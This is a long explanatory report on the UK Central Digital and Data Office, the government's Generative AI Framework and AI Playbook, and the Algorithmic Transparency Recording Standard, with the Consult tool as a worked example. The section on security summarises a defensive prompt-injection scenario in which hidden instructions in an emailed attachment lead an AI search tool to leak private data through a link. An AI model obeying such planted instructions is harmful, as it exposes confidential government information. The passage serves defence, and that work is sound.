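# The UK Central Digital and Data Office: generative AI guidance and algorithmic transparency in government

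## What the Central Digital and Data Office was and who holds its work now

The Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO) was the part of the UK government that set digital, data and technology policy for central departments from 2021 to January 2025. Its officials worked on the first government guidance for British civil servants on ChatGPT and similar tools, published in June 2023. They then wrote the Generative AI Framework for HMG (the Framework; HMG is His Majesty's Government) and helped to run the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), the template and rules by which public bodies publish information about the algorithms they use. Officials now work under successors to CDDO's AI rules. A caseworker who drafts a letter with a chatbot, for example, should follow the Artificial Intelligence Playbook for the UK Government (the Playbook), which grew out of the Framework. Every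 government department now has to follow the ATRS, and a benefit claimant who wonders whether software scored their claim can look for an ATRS record, the published entry for a single tool.

The UK government's *Guidance to civil servants on use of generative AI* (2023) defined generative AI as artificial intelligence that people can use to create new text, images, video, audio or code. A large language model (LLM) is a large neural network that is trained on text and produces text in response to a prompt.

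### Why the Cabinet Office created CDDO

Before 2021, the Government Digital Service (GDS), which ministers set up in 2011, did most of the central digital work. It was part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and coordinates other departments. GDS built shared products such as the GOV.UK website and ran the standards and controls that other departments had to meet. In 2020 the Cabinet Office and the culture department asked an advisory group, the Digital Economy Council, how Britain could have the world's leading digital government. The UK government's *Organising for digital delivery (progress update, February 2022)* (2022) lists the council's eight recommendations. The council wanted the government to "re-focus and add teeth to the centre" and to have a head of the digital function at the rank of permanent secretary, the grade of the official who runs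 a department.

Alex Chisholm, then chief operating officer of the civil service, began recruiting a Government Chief Digital Officer in August 2020. Everyone recommended Paul Willmott, Chisholm wrote in the Government Digital Service's *New year, new DDaT leadership* (2021) (DDaT is digital, data and technology), but Willmott already had a large job at LEGO and meant to keep it. Chisholm and ministers therefore turned the post into the new office, with the same responsibilities. Willmott became its chair, and Joanna Davinson, who had run digital work at the Home Office, ran its daily operations. The council had asked for a full-time head of top rank, but Davinson was a director general, one grade below permanent secretary, and Chisholm was the permanent secretary responsible for the office.

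Official pages give different start dates for the Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO). Chisholm announced it on 12 January 2021, in the Cabinet Office's *Government strengthens digital leadership*, and planned to open it in early February. The closing notice on CDDO's GOV.UK page gives its start date as April 2021.

The division of work with GDS changed in those same months. In January the Cabinet Office left standards, controls and assurance with Tom Read, the new chief executive of GDS. By April, Davinson and Read had agreed a different split, which they set out in the Government Digital Service's *The next steps for digital, data and technology in government* (2021). CDDO would lead the profession and take on "putting the strategy, standards and assurance mechanisms in place", as quoted in Civil Service World's *Scores of GDS staff moved to new Central Digital and Data Office*. GDS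 would build and support products for departments to use. Under this split, guidance on AI fell to CDDO. Civil Service World estimated that at least 100 staff changed employer, but they stayed in the same Whitechapel building, which the two bodies shared.

### What CDDO could make departments do

CDDO was not backed by an Act of Parliament. Its strongest way to influence departments was through spend controls, under which they must get central approval for larger digital and technology spending. According to the UK government's progress update, by February 2022 CDDO required departments to submit pipelines of their technology plans and was extending the system to arm's-length bodies. These are public organisations, such as the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, that work at a distance from ministers but answer to a sponsoring department. The government said the spending under review came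 to billions of pounds. CDDO later issued a sixth version of the controls, with an online service for applications and a framework for rating a project's risk and importance.

CDDO also influenced departments through senior officials. From February 2021 it reviewed each department's progress every quarter, in meetings that Davinson chaired jointly with Cat Little, the Treasury's director general for public spending. Little oversaw departments' budgets and could see when they ignored CDDO's advice. CDDO also set up a Digital and Data Board of permanent secretaries. In the 2021 Spending Review, CDDO coordinated the departments' digital bids and advised the Treasury on them, and the government earmarked £2.6 billion for cyber security and replacing old systems.

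CDDO also wrote standards, among them the Secure by Design principles for protecting digital services from attack, which still apply. In 2022 it launched a roadmap for 2022 to 2025, *Transforming for a Digital Future*, in which all central departments committed to looking systematically for opportunities in emerging technologies. In its first AI rules, the June 2023 guidance, the UK government cited that commitment when it encouraged civil servants to be curious about generative AI, and it also warned them about sensitive data.

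These levers cover some uses of AI better than others. A department needs spending approval to buy a large AI system, but a civil servant can open a free chatbot in a browser without any approval of this kind. For that kind of use, CDDO had to rely on written guidance and on departments to enforce it among their own staff.

### Three moves in two years

CDDO stayed in the Cabinet Office until July 2024, when the incoming Labour government moved it and GDS to the year-old Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). CDDO had been running the ATRS jointly with a DSIT team, so the move put both teams in the same department. The two had launched a new public repository of records in March 2024, as the Responsible Tech Adoption Unit's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2024) describes.

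In January 2025 DSIT merged CDDO, GDS, the Geospatial Commission and the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, a team that builds AI tools for government, into one body that kept the name GDS. This reversed the 2021 split, as a review under the former minister Francis Maude had recommended in 2023. The two halves of the ATRS team also became one, according to the Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). For the next eighteen months GDS was responsible for the government's AI rules, under the secretary of state at DSIT.

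Andy Burnham's new government ended that in July 2026 by breaking up DSIT. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) sets out where the department's functions went. GDS moved to the enlarged Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, while responsibility for AI strategy and public sector AI adoption moved to the Cabinet Office. The AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models, also moved to the Cabinet Office. A new AI Taskforce at the centre of government is to drive the overall strategy, and the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) named Lord Vallance as its chair.

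Two commentaries published a week later raised concerns about this. Civil Service World's *AI strategy is only as strong as its digital and data foundations* (2026) argued that separating AI policy from digital and data policy would make good decisions harder in an already complicated field. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, was more concerned with political weight. In Ball's account, GDS had its early successes because the Cabinet Office backed it and could strong-arm reluctant departments, whereas the culture department has traditionally had little clout. This is a forecast made before anyone could observe the new arrangement at work, but it points to a real weakness, because rules without statutory force depend heavily on the standing of whoever issues them.

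Ball also reported a different account from Tom Loosemore, a co-founder of GDS, who understood that the business department would oversee AI adoption. The two accounts may be compatible if Loosemore meant adoption by companies and the Cabinet Office meant adoption by government, but Ball did not draw that distinction. The Cabinet Office's statement is the better authority on the public sector.

### Who maintains the Playbook and the ATRS today

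No public document shows who has been responsible for the ATRS and the Playbook since July 2026. GDS, now inside the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, is the most likely owner of both, though the evidence is stronger for the ATRS.

The Government Digital Service's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*, the official home page of the standard, named GDS as the body in charge in March 2026. The ATRS team is part of GDS, which moved as a whole, and the Cabinet Office announced no exception. In the same month, the government's catalogue of open standards, under the heading *Algorithmic Transparency Reporting Standard*, still listed the maintainers as CDDO and CDEI (the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an earlier name of the DSIT team that had shared the work), although neither body still existed. The contact address on the Hub was for DSIT, which no longer exists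 either.

GDS published the Playbook, and in June 2026 its *Guidance for AI adoption* still gave the Responsible Data and AI Team as the contact for the work and listed a planned update to the chapter on buying AI. But the Playbook is guidance for AI adoption, and the Cabinet Office took over public sector AI adoption in July. The Cabinet Office did not mention the Playbook in its fact sheet or say whether the team that maintains it would move. GDS's list of its own responsibilities from that month covers best-practice guidance in general and AI products for use across government, but names neither the Playbook nor the ATRS. GDS is the best first contact for an official who needs a ruling on either, though it may refer questions about the Playbook to the Cabinet Office.

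### Law, policy and guidance

How much the uncertainty matters depends on what kind of rule each document is. A statute, or Act of Parliament, binds everyone it covers, and regulators and courts can enforce it. The Freedom of Information Act 2000 is the relevant comparison because it gives people a legal right to ask public bodies for information and a way to complain when a body refuses.

Departments must comply with a mandatory government policy such as the ATRS, but the pressure to do so comes from ministers, senior officials and the centre of government, and the policy gives outsiders no right to demand compliance. The ATRS began as a pilot, which the Cabinet Office's *What is our new Algorithmic Transparency Standard* (2021) introduced. The government made it compulsory for departments on 6 February 2024, in its response to a consultation on AI regulation. The UK government's *Algorithmic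 Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) set out the details and included arm's-length bodies that serve or routinely deal with the public. Permanent secretaries approved the scope, and because they run the departments, the mandate depends largely on their agreement in practice. The policy borrows its exemptions from the Freedom of Information Act but not the Act's enforcement powers, and it contains no penalty for a department that publishes nothing. The ATRS is only a recommendation for local councils and the rest of the wider public sector.

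Guidance is advice on how to act well and within existing rules. The UK government's *Generative AI Framework for HMG* (2024) was labelled guidance until it was withdrawn, and the Playbook (UK government, 2025) has the same label. An official who departs from guidance does not break the law just by doing so, but the conduct may still breach data protection law or the department's own AI policy, which the Playbook tells staff to follow.

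The Playbook (UK government, 2025) can obscure this because it uses "must" for duties of different strength. Use of AI "must be lawful", but the law applies regardless of the Playbook. Teams that develop a service "must use the government Service Standard", which is a separate government rule. Central departments "must document" their algorithmic tools, which restates the ATRS policy. But the Playbook cites no law or policy for its statement that officials "must ensure that AI systems generate a positive impact on stakeholders". Anyone judging compliance therefore has to check where each "must" comes from before calling a lapse a breach.

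The main documents, in order of date, are these:

| Date | Document | Kind | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Algorithmic Transparency Standard, first version | Standard for piloting | Replaced by later versions |
| 2022 | *Transforming for a Digital Future* | Roadmap of departmental commitments | Ran to 2025 |
| 29 June 2023 | *Guidance to civil servants on use of generative AI* | Guidance | Superseded by the Framework |
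| 18 January 2024 | The Framework | Guidance | Withdrawn; superseded by the Playbook |
| 6 February 2024 | Response to the AI regulation consultation | Government policy | Made the ATRS mandatory for departments |
| 17 December 2024 | ATRS scope and exemptions policy | Mandatory policy | In force |
| 10 February 2025 | The Playbook | Guidance | Current |
| May 2025 | ATRS version 4 | Standard under the mandatory policy | Replaced the earlier template |
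| January 2026 | Data and AI Ethics Framework, new edition | Guidance | Current |

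## Using generative AI under the government's guidance

### The June 2023 rules for public chatbots

The first rules mostly concerned civil servants who used public chatbots such as ChatGPT and Google's Bard. In its June 2023 guidance, the UK government let staff register for these tools with a gov.uk email address, but they could never enter personal data or classified or sensitive information, or reveal government plans that were not already public. For example, an official who asks a chatbot to compare three possible tax changes may disclose which changes ministers are considering, even without uploading a secret document.

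The guidance included examples of proper and improper use. Officials could ask how a country measures its greenhouse gas emissions, or get a summary of a published article for the annex of a briefing. They could not ask a public chatbot to write a paper on a change of policy, because the prompt would reveal the change, or to analyse a data set without its owner's consent. Specialists could do more. One team had used generative AI to analyse reports on obstetric care, which was acceptable because the tool ran on a government server and the data identified no patients.

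Officials also had to treat the output as unreliable and check its facts against other sources. They could not use a chatbot as their only source on a topic. If they used its text, even with small changes, they had to name the tool in a footnote, with its web address and any sources they had given it.

In *The use of generative AI in government* (2023), the Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO) said that its guidance built on advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber security authority, and that it planned to review the guidance after six months. The guidance suited individuals using generative AI in a browser but gave little help to teams that wanted to buy or build a system. CDDO wrote the Framework for those teams.

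### From the Framework to the Playbook

David Knott, the UK government's chief technology officer, called the Framework "necessarily incomplete and dynamic" in its foreword. He wrote that best practice did not yet exist in many areas and that CDDO would update the text frequently as it learned more. The Framework also focused on LLMs and contained little about other kinds of generative AI.

The full revision came almost 13 months later, when GDS replaced the Framework with the Playbook. *Launching the Artificial Intelligence Playbook for the UK Government* (Government Digital Service, 2025) commits GDS to updating the Playbook regularly too. But the Playbook's update log records no changes since publication, and GDS has put its newer advice in separate documents.

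The Playbook covers all kinds of AI, so its principles apply to a statistical model that flags suspect benefit claims as well as to a chatbot. The Government Digital Service (GDS) added case studies and sections on user research, business cases, quality assurance and team governance. It moved advice on building AI systems into online courses and *AI Insights*, a technical series on subjects such as prompt engineering and synthetic data. Developers now need to read both the Playbook and the series.

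Both documents have ten principles, in the same order and with similar headings. GDS made larger changes to the text beneath the headings:

| Subject | Framework (2024) | Playbook (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics (Principle 2) | Generative AI should not replace strategic decision-making | Omits that sentence; adds a duty to research people's needs and engage the public "as appropriate" |
| Security (Principle 3) | Know where a tool processes government data and who can reach it | Meet the Secure by Design principles and the government's Cyber Security Standard |
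| Human control (Principle 4) | A trained person reviews outputs, and people validate all decisions that the outputs feed into | People validate high-risk decisions that AI influences |
| Choice of tool (Principle 6) | Be open to using generative AI | Be open to AI, and to the conclusion that another technology is better |
| Openness (Principle 7) | Mentions the ATRS as a way to publish information | Requires the ATRS for departments and some arm's-length bodies |

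The change to human control matters most. CDDO had asked for people to validate every decision that used generative AI, while GDS asks for this only when the risk is high. GDS did not give a reason, but the wider scope probably made the old rule unworkable, since nobody could check every result from a system that sorts thousands of letters a day.

### Choosing the tool and checking the law

A team first decides whether it needs AI at all. Principles 1 and 6 require the team to know what AI does badly and to choose the technology that fits the task. The Playbook advises teams to start with what users need, and to prefer problems that only AI can solve or where AI has significant advantages. User researchers should watch how people do the task now to give the team a baseline. GDS warns against fully automating significant decisions and against using AI on its own where it could harm someone's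 health, safety or rights.

The department decides how much better than the baseline a tool has to be. If it chose a poor tool, a comparison with the baseline should show that. Accuracy figures alone may not, because staff who distrust an accurate tool may ignore its recommendations.

Principle 2 requires teams to use generative AI lawfully and ethically, and they should consult lawyers and data protection staff early. Teams that process personal data with innovative technology need a data protection impact assessment. In it, they describe the data, why they are using it, the risks to people and the measures against those risks. If a high risk remains, they must consult the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, before they start. An auditor can check the timing of the assessment fairly easily by comparing its date with the date the tool went live.

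One legal passage in the Playbook is out of date. GDS wrote that Article 22 of the UK General Data Protection Regulation prohibited decisions based solely on automated processing if they had legal or similarly significant effects on people. Later in 2025, Parliament used the Data (Use and Access) Act to replace that article with rules that permit more automated decisions under safeguards. Teams should ask their lawyers what the law now allows, but GDS's guidance is still that a person should make such decisions.

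### Keeping official information secure

In 2023, officials had to keep sensitive and personal information out of public chatbots. Under the stricter rule in the UK government's Playbook, they must not enter any official information unless it has been published or cleared for publication. GDS allows exceptions for products with different data terms in a commercial licence, such as Microsoft Copilot.

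Departments decide which products to license and what staff may put into them. Central advice on this is not fully settled. The Government Digital Service publishes AI guidance and examples for public servants on its AI Knowledge Hub website. A draft page there, *Using AI ethically and sustainably*, tells staff to use systems that their department provides and to leave out personal information. Read strictly, this advice would stop a caseworker from drafting a reply to a named person, even in an approved tool. A department that wants staff to use AI for such replies needs a clear rule of its own.

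Under Principle 3, teams that build a system must also ensure that the service complies with Secure by Design before it goes live. They also have to plan for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. In one scenario in the Playbook, an attacker emails an official an attachment with hidden instructions. When the official's AI search tool reads it, the tool produces a link that can send private data to an outside website. GDS suggests filters but accepts that none can guarantee protection, so each department has to judge how much risk it will take. To detect attacks, GDS recommends that teams log and audit all prompts.

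Some failures come from earlier mistakes in file permissions. A search assistant may show an official confidential files that the official could always have opened but had never found. GDS therefore tells departments to review access rights before switching on such a tool, and to keep reviewing them afterwards.

### Where a person checks the output

Under Principle 4, the team must decide where people control the system. GDS accepts that nobody can read a chatbot's answers before the public sees them. The team must instead test the chatbot fully before launch, check it regularly afterwards and let users report problems to a person.

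GDS's own pilot, GOV.UK Chat, shows how hard it is to judge when test results are good enough. The chatbot answers questions from government web pages, and experts assessed its accuracy at 80%. The Playbook describes this figure in one case study as a threshold that the team achieved, and in another as a sign that accuracy had to improve before launch. Neither case study gives the accuracy that a public launch would require.

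GDS is stricter about tools whose output a person has time to read. A person must review any irreversible action, such as sending an email, before generative AI takes it. Human input must also be "meaningful". How much human input a system needs depends on the complexity of the output, its possible impact and the specialist knowledge involved, but GDS doesn't quantify these factors.

A hypothetical example shows what a department has to decide for itself. Suppose a tool drafts 2,000 replies to the public each week, and 2% of the drafts contain an error that could mislead the recipient. Reviewers read every draft and catch 90% of the errors.

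- Drafts with errors: 2,000 × 0.02 = 40
- Errors caught: 40 × 0.90 = 36
- Wrong replies sent: 40 − 36 = 4 a week, or about 200 a year

GDS sets no maximum error rate, so the department has to choose one, preferably a different one for each kind of mistake. Four letters with the wrong appeal deadline could make people lose their right to appeal, which is more serious than the nuisance of four with the wrong opening hours.

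It also has to decide how much time to spend on review. At three minutes a draft, review takes 100 hours a week, the work of nearly three full-time staff. If managers cut costs by having reviewers read a random tenth of the drafts, about 36 of the 40 wrong replies would go out. That would also break the rule on reviewing emails before they are sent. Glancing at every draft for ten seconds would arguably follow the rule but might not catch many more errors.

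The catch rate is hard to know. The department can count its reviewers' 36 corrections a week, but the count would be the same if the tool had made 72 errors and the reviewers had missed half. To find out, someone else has to recheck replies that the reviewers approved, say a random 100 each week. If 4 of the 2,000 replies are wrong, about four in five of these weekly checks will find no errors. If 36 are wrong, only about one in six will find none, so a couple of months of checks would distinguish the two cases fairly well. GDS asks for regular checks of live tools but does not specify a sample size or a result that should make a department stop using one.

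### Buying, maintaining and retiring the system

Under Principle 8, teams should involve commercial staff from the start. The UK government's Playbook requires assurance for digital technology spending above £100,000 if the public will use the product, and above £1 million otherwise. Investments approaching £10 million typically need a full business case under the Treasury's Green Book. A small subscription, or an AI feature that a supplier adds to software the department already has, could fall below all these thresholds.

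The Government Digital Service's *Data and AI Ethics Framework*, which covers data projects as well as AI, has the most specific questions for suppliers. It advises buyers to consider asking how accurate a system is, whether it has known biases and, for an LLM, how often it has been observed to hallucinate (produce plausible but false statements) and under what conditions. The answers would give the department in the letter example a starting estimate of its 2% error rate, but the department would still have to test the tool on its own letters.

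After the purchase, Principle 5 makes the team responsible for the system until it has been securely shut down. The team should monitor for drift, a decline in performance as real cases start to differ from the data the system learned from. It must test every update quantitatively and should be able to go back to the earlier version. This matters for bought tools because a supplier may change the underlying model, and last year's error rate may no longer apply. If a department cannot produce test results for the version its staff are using, it has probably not met Principle 5.

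GDS also wants a named senior owner for each project and a live inventory of every AI system in the organisation. Principle 10 requires documented routes for review and escalation, and either an AI review board or a board for the programme. An ethics committee is optional. Departments decide who sits on these boards and what the boards can stop.

Principle 9 covers skills, and central government provides much of the help, mainly through free courses. More than 221,000 civil servants took part in the AI for All training programme between October 2025 and February 2026, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*. Departments still need to test whether a reviewer can spot a wrong appeal deadline, because attendance does not show that.

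### Telling the people affected

Principle 7 of the UK government's Playbook requires openness. It requires ATRS records, and teams should also label automated replies. For example, a chatbot's answer should include a line saying that an automated AI chatbot wrote it.

A letter that software drafts and an official approves is a less obvious case, because the reply is not fully automated. GDS recommends elsewhere in the Playbook that teams "clearly signpost" when they have used AI to create content, which seems to cover such letters. In the later ethics framework, GDS asks for "appropriate disclosure" and leaves the wording and placement to the team. Neither document has an equivalent of the precise footnote from 2023.

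Before a tool goes live, the team must also set up a clear way for people to challenge its decisions and a process for correcting or withdrawing it. A department could follow the labelling advice and still fail to meet this requirement if recipients' reports of wrong letters go to a general inbox that nobody on the AI team reads.

### What GDS has added since 2025

The largest additions concern AI agents, systems that choose and carry out a series of actions with little human involvement. The Playbook describes them in three short paragraphs and sets no separate controls for them. GDS added four articles on agents to its technical series in April 2025 and has since revised at least two of them.

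In its *AI Insights* series, the Government Digital Service (GDS) has an article on agentic AI, updated in December 2025, that covers software that engineers build. GDS warns against full autonomy and against putting a prototype straight into live use, and it wants every system to log its actions. The article on integrated agents, updated in March 2026, covers automations that ordinary staff can set up in office software by describing what they want. GDS advises staff to begin with simple, predictable tasks and to test each agent before it touches live data. A manager or responsible officer should approve the agent in writing, and the organisation should add it to an inventory and monitor it. GDS leaves the actual procedures to each team and department.

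These steps are more concrete than the ten principles, but they do not settle how an agent can be useful if a person must review every email it sends. The NCSC came closer to an answer in its interim guidance for organisations in general, published in August 2026 and summarised in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026). The NCSC advises organisations to decide first whether an agent only makes suggestions, acts with a person's approval at each step or acts alone, and then to apply stronger controls the more freely it acts. It also advises them not to rely on safety features built into the model. It plans to replace this interim advice with formal guidance.

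The Government Digital Service (GDS) also rewrote its ethics guidance, last updated in 2020. The new edition came out on 18 December 2025, although GDS's timeline gives January 2026. According to GDS's *Building trust in data and AI* (2025), more than 100 users across government gave feedback, and GDS added a self-assessment tool and principles on privacy, safety, societal impact and environmental sustainability. Teams now have to record how much of a process is automated and name the people who oversee it. GDS planned another version for the first half of 2026, and its timeline of work on AI adoption also listed an interactive edition for April 2026.

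In the same answer that gave the training figure, the minister said that the AI Knowledge Hub "supersedes" the Playbook, but the Playbook appears to remain in use. The Government Digital Service (GDS) added the Playbook to the Hub in December 2025, according to its *Prime Minister's AI Exemplars*. In May 2026, the National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) still listed the Playbook among current cross-government guidance. Officials should continue to follow it unless GDS withdraws it.

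### Whether broad principles can settle hard cases

A sceptic could object that principles this broad settle few of the cases officials find difficult. In the letter example, one manager could give reviewers three minutes per draft and another ten seconds, and both could claim meaningful human control. An auditor could not prove either wrong from the text of the Playbook.

Defenders of the guidance can reply that it was never meant to settle such cases alone. GDS tells staff to follow their own organisation's policies and involve its assurance teams. A single national error rate would make little sense for services as different as parking enquiries and disability benefits. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending, gives audit committees questions to ask their organisations about why they are using AI, what risks they must manage and how they ensure they adopt it responsibly.

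This reply holds only where departments have set their own standards. According to Compare the Cloud's *Every UK Government Department Now Uses AI*, 63% of departments have a formal AI strategy, up from 35% in 2025, but more than a third still have none. Even a department with a strategy may not have decided how many wrong letters it will accept. GDS could leave these numbers to departments and still require each one to write down its acceptable error rate, its method of review and the result that would make it switch a tool off. The Playbook asks teams to document the stages at which people review the output, but not those figures.

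## Publishing a record of an algorithmic tool

The ATRS covers fewer uses of AI than the Playbook, but its requirements are more specific. CDDO published the first version with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in November 2021. The standard has two tiers because, according to the Cabinet Office, a study had recommended basic information for the general public and more detail for experts such as academics and journalists.

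Central departments, councils, police forces and regulators then piloted the standard. The government made it mandatory for central departments in February 2024 and settled the scope and exemptions that December. In May 2025 the Government Digital Service released version 4, which separates the data developers used to build a model from the data the tool handles in daily use. The separation suits LLMs better, because a department that rents a model from a company such as OpenAI has no training data of its own to describe. The template may change again, as the government has been considering recommendations from a review that drew on international experts, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site.

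Consult, a tool for analysing public consultations, illustrates the procedure. The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence built it to spare officials from sorting and counting thousands of written answers by hand. Officials upload the answers, and an LLM classifies each one by whether it supports the proposal, drafts a list of themes and matches the answers to them. DSIT's *Consult*, the tool's ATRS record, gives the example of a consultation on advertising unhealthy food, where the themes might include "freedom of choice" and "making healthy food cheaper".

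### Whether a tool needs a record

All government departments are in scope, but only some arm's-length bodies are. In its scope policy, the UK government expects the scope to include HM Land Registry but not the National Infrastructure Commission, which does not routinely deal with the public. Bodies outside the Freedom of Information Act are also exempt. The rollout began with 17 departments, including DSIT, which owns Consult.

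A tool needs a record if it interacts directly with the public, or if it significantly influences a decision-making process that affects the public in any way, such as by changing people's income, rights or access to a service. The influence can be significant even when an official takes the final decision, as with a model that scores benefit claims or sorts cases into a queue.

Whether software is in scope depends on what it is used for. A department that uses text recognition to digitise old papers for an archive does not need a record. If it uses the same software to read paper application forms, it probably does need one, because applicants could lose out if the software misreads their handwriting.

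Consult is in scope because the UK government includes tools that process what people have submitted. One of its listed examples, a tool that summarises the public's submissions for officials who will then take decisions, closely matches Consult. Consultations are still an awkward case, because models that support broad policy-making are usually out of scope, and officials use consultation results to make policy, not to decide individual cases. Consult is in scope even though DSIT wrote in the record that the tool makes no decisions and that no citizens interact with it.

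Under the last condition, a record is compulsory only once the tool reaches its pilot (or beta) phase. In its guidance on the template, the Responsible Tech Adoption Unit wrote in one place that it would publish records only for tools in production, and in another that it would include pilots. That text predates the scope policy, so teams should follow the policy and publish at the pilot stage.

In May 2025 DSIT listed Consult's phase as "Pre-deployment", which would have made the record voluntary, but officials were already testing the tool on real consultations. According to the UK government's *Innovation and prototyping*, the first live test was on a Scottish Government consultation in February 2025, and several others followed. *Government-built AI 'Consult' Saves Thousands of Staff Days* (Horton, 2025) reported that officials had also used Consult on more than 50,000 responses to a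 review of the water industry, which informed the decision to abolish the regulator Ofwat. The phase should have been "Beta/Pilot", which makes a record compulsory. DSIT had still not changed the label by May 2026.

The policy does not directly specify who should publish a record when several departments use the same tool. It makes organisations responsible for the tools they use, but it also refers to one record per tool. Another department that uses Consult can probably rely on DSIT's record, though it should check this with the ATRS team.

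### What a department may withhold

The UK government asks departments to imagine that they have written a full internal record of a tool and that someone has requested it under the Freedom of Information Act. If the department would release everything, it must publish the whole record. If it would black out some parts, it should remove those parts or make them less specific, and publish the rest. It should withhold the whole record only in the rare case where it would refuse to confirm that the tool exists.

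Some of the Act's exemptions do not apply to ATRS records. A department can refuse an ordinary request that would cost too much to answer, but it cannot use cost as a reason for not publishing a record. Privacy is rarely a reason either, because a record describes a tool, not the people whose data the tool processes.

In one place the policy wrongly cites section 23 of the Act for commercial sensitivity, and in another it correctly cites section 43. Section 43 covers trade secrets and commercial interests, while section 23 covers information from or about security bodies such as MI5. Section 23 is an absolute exemption, but under section 43 a public body must weigh the public interest in disclosure before it withholds anything. An official who relied on section 23 to protect a supplier would skip that step.

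The UK government warns departments not to apply section 43 too broadly, and tells them to state the expected level of transparency in their invitations to tender. A supplier that objects to revealing how its product works can usually agree to a general description. A general description also suits fraud detection, where too much detail could help people evade the checks. The policy recommends that departments write "EXEMPT" and a general reason in any field they withhold. The Responsible Tech Adoption Unit also recommends that teams complete a record even if they cannot publish it, because answering the questions makes them think through the tool's risks.

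Consult raised few of these problems. The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence built the tool without an outside supplier and published the code. DSIT did not mark any field in the record as exempt.

### What the record contains

Tier 1 fits on one sheet of the template. The team gives the tool's name, a description in a couple of plain sentences, a web address and a team email address. Tier 2 takes up eight more sheets, according to the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard template* (2021), whose current version dates from May 2025. DSIT published Consult's record six days after that update, apparently in the older layout, which does not separate development data from operational data. The main subjects of Tier 2 are these:

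| Subject | What the team must give | Consult's record |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | The organisation, the senior responsible owner (the official accountable for the tool) and any supplier | The director of the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence; no supplier |
| Rationale | The purpose, the benefits, the previous process and the alternatives | The team rejected an older method, BERTopic, partly because users found its topics hard to understand |
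| Decisions | How officials use the output, how often, who reviews it and how people can appeal | Officials review the themes and can edit them; no appeals process |
| Technology and data | The phase, models, test results, data and access to it | GPT-4o, which the team tested on past consultations and invented responses |
| Risks | Impact assessments, and each risk with the measures against it | Four risks, including bias in the model |

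Tier 2 gives specialists information such as test results. Two policy advisers and the AI each sorted 200 responses to each of three questions, and DSIT compared their answers with those of a senior adviser. The AI's answers matched the senior adviser's about 95% of the time on whether a response was relevant, about 85% of the time on whether it supported the proposal, and only 62% of the time on its themes.

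In DSIT's figures, the AI scored below both advisers on themes, with the advisers at 70% to 73%. DSIT nevertheless wrote that one adviser outperformed the AI and the other did about as well as the AI. It added that this measure gives no credit for partly correct answers, though that presumably lowered the advisers' scores too. In the AI's favour, the two advisers agreed only 62% of the time, which suggests that many responses have no single correct set of themes.

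Consult's record is thinner on impact assessments. In a fictional example, the Responsible Tech Adoption Unit gives each assessment's title and completion date and links to the full text. DSIT wrote only that Consult's data protection impact assessment was complete and that each department using the tool must do its own. By contrast, the Public Sector Fraud Authority's *Fraud Risk Assessment Accelerator*, the record of an LLM tool that drafts assessments of fraud risk, gives the impact assessment's conclusion that no material risks remained and the date the senior responsible owner approved the assessment. However, that record is weaker on performance, because the authority wrote that experts had reviewed the tool's output but did not publish their results.

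Teams must also list the tool's risks and what they are doing about them. For Consult, DSIT named bias in the model, the difficulty of explaining its conclusions and its unfamiliarity with specialist terms, and gave measures against each. It also mentioned legal concerns about whether officials would still properly read and consider every response, but said only that it was working with lawyers and departments on these.

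In the appeals field, a team describes how people can challenge a decision or explains why they cannot. DSIT explained that Consult makes no decisions and that each department handles complaints about its own consultations. This answers the question, although people would probably never find out if the tool put their response under the wrong theme. The Responsible Tech Adoption Unit made the field compulsory for fully automated decisions under the old Article 22. Teams should still complete it for any tool that makes decisions without a person.

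### Who clears the record and when it must change

Each central department has a single point of contact for the ATRS, who finds the tools in scope and coordinates the records. A separate lead writes each record, using information from the staff who use the tool, the data scientists and any supplier. The lead then clears the text with the relevant people, who may include data ethics staff, lawyers, the communications team and senior leaders. Each department decides who must approve the record.

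The Responsible Tech Adoption Unit estimated that writing a record takes three to five hours once the lead has the information. The estimate predates version 4, which GDS designed to need less redrafting. Gathering the information and getting clearance probably take much longer. In 2024 the unit offered to guide groups of teams through the process and planned about nine weeks for each group.

The lead sends the finished record to the ATRS team, which checks that the language is clear and no field is missing, then publishes it. The team does not test the tool or verify the claims. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026), a comparison of China and the UK, describes the British system as self-declared, with the senior responsible owner accountable for accuracy. A published record therefore shows what a department has said about its tool, and a reader who doubts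 it has to look for other sources.

The scope policy sets no deadline for publishing after a pilot begins. However, according to the UK government's *Working in the open*, GDS set departments a target of publishing records by the end of 2025 for tools they had identified by March of that year. The target excluded arm's-length bodies and tools identified later. The Responsible Tech Adoption Unit advised teams to start drafting the record while still designing the tool.

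The unit recommends that teams review a record every few months after publishing it. They should update it when the tool changes and mark it "Retired" when they stop using the tool, but they do not have to rewrite it when GDS changes the template. For example, the Public Sector Fraud Authority updated its record in May 2026, when its tool entered public beta, to give the new model and the current number of users (143).

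DSIT should have made similar changes for Consult. In May 2026, months after the work on the water review, Consult's record still described a few test users. The entry on human review also needed more detail. DSIT's press release *Government built Humphrey AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* announced that the department would soon use Consult on major consultations without officials reviewing every response individually, though they would still review the themes and how the tool had sorted responses into them.

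There is a practical case for not having officials review every response. They took a median of 23 seconds per response to review Consult's themes, according to DSIT's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*. At that speed, 50,000 responses would take one person about 320 hours. But someone who answers a consultation may reasonably want to know whether an official will read the answer, and they cannot find out from DSIT's record. DSIT could fix this by stating what share of responses officials read in each consultation.

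### How spend controls ask about the ATRS

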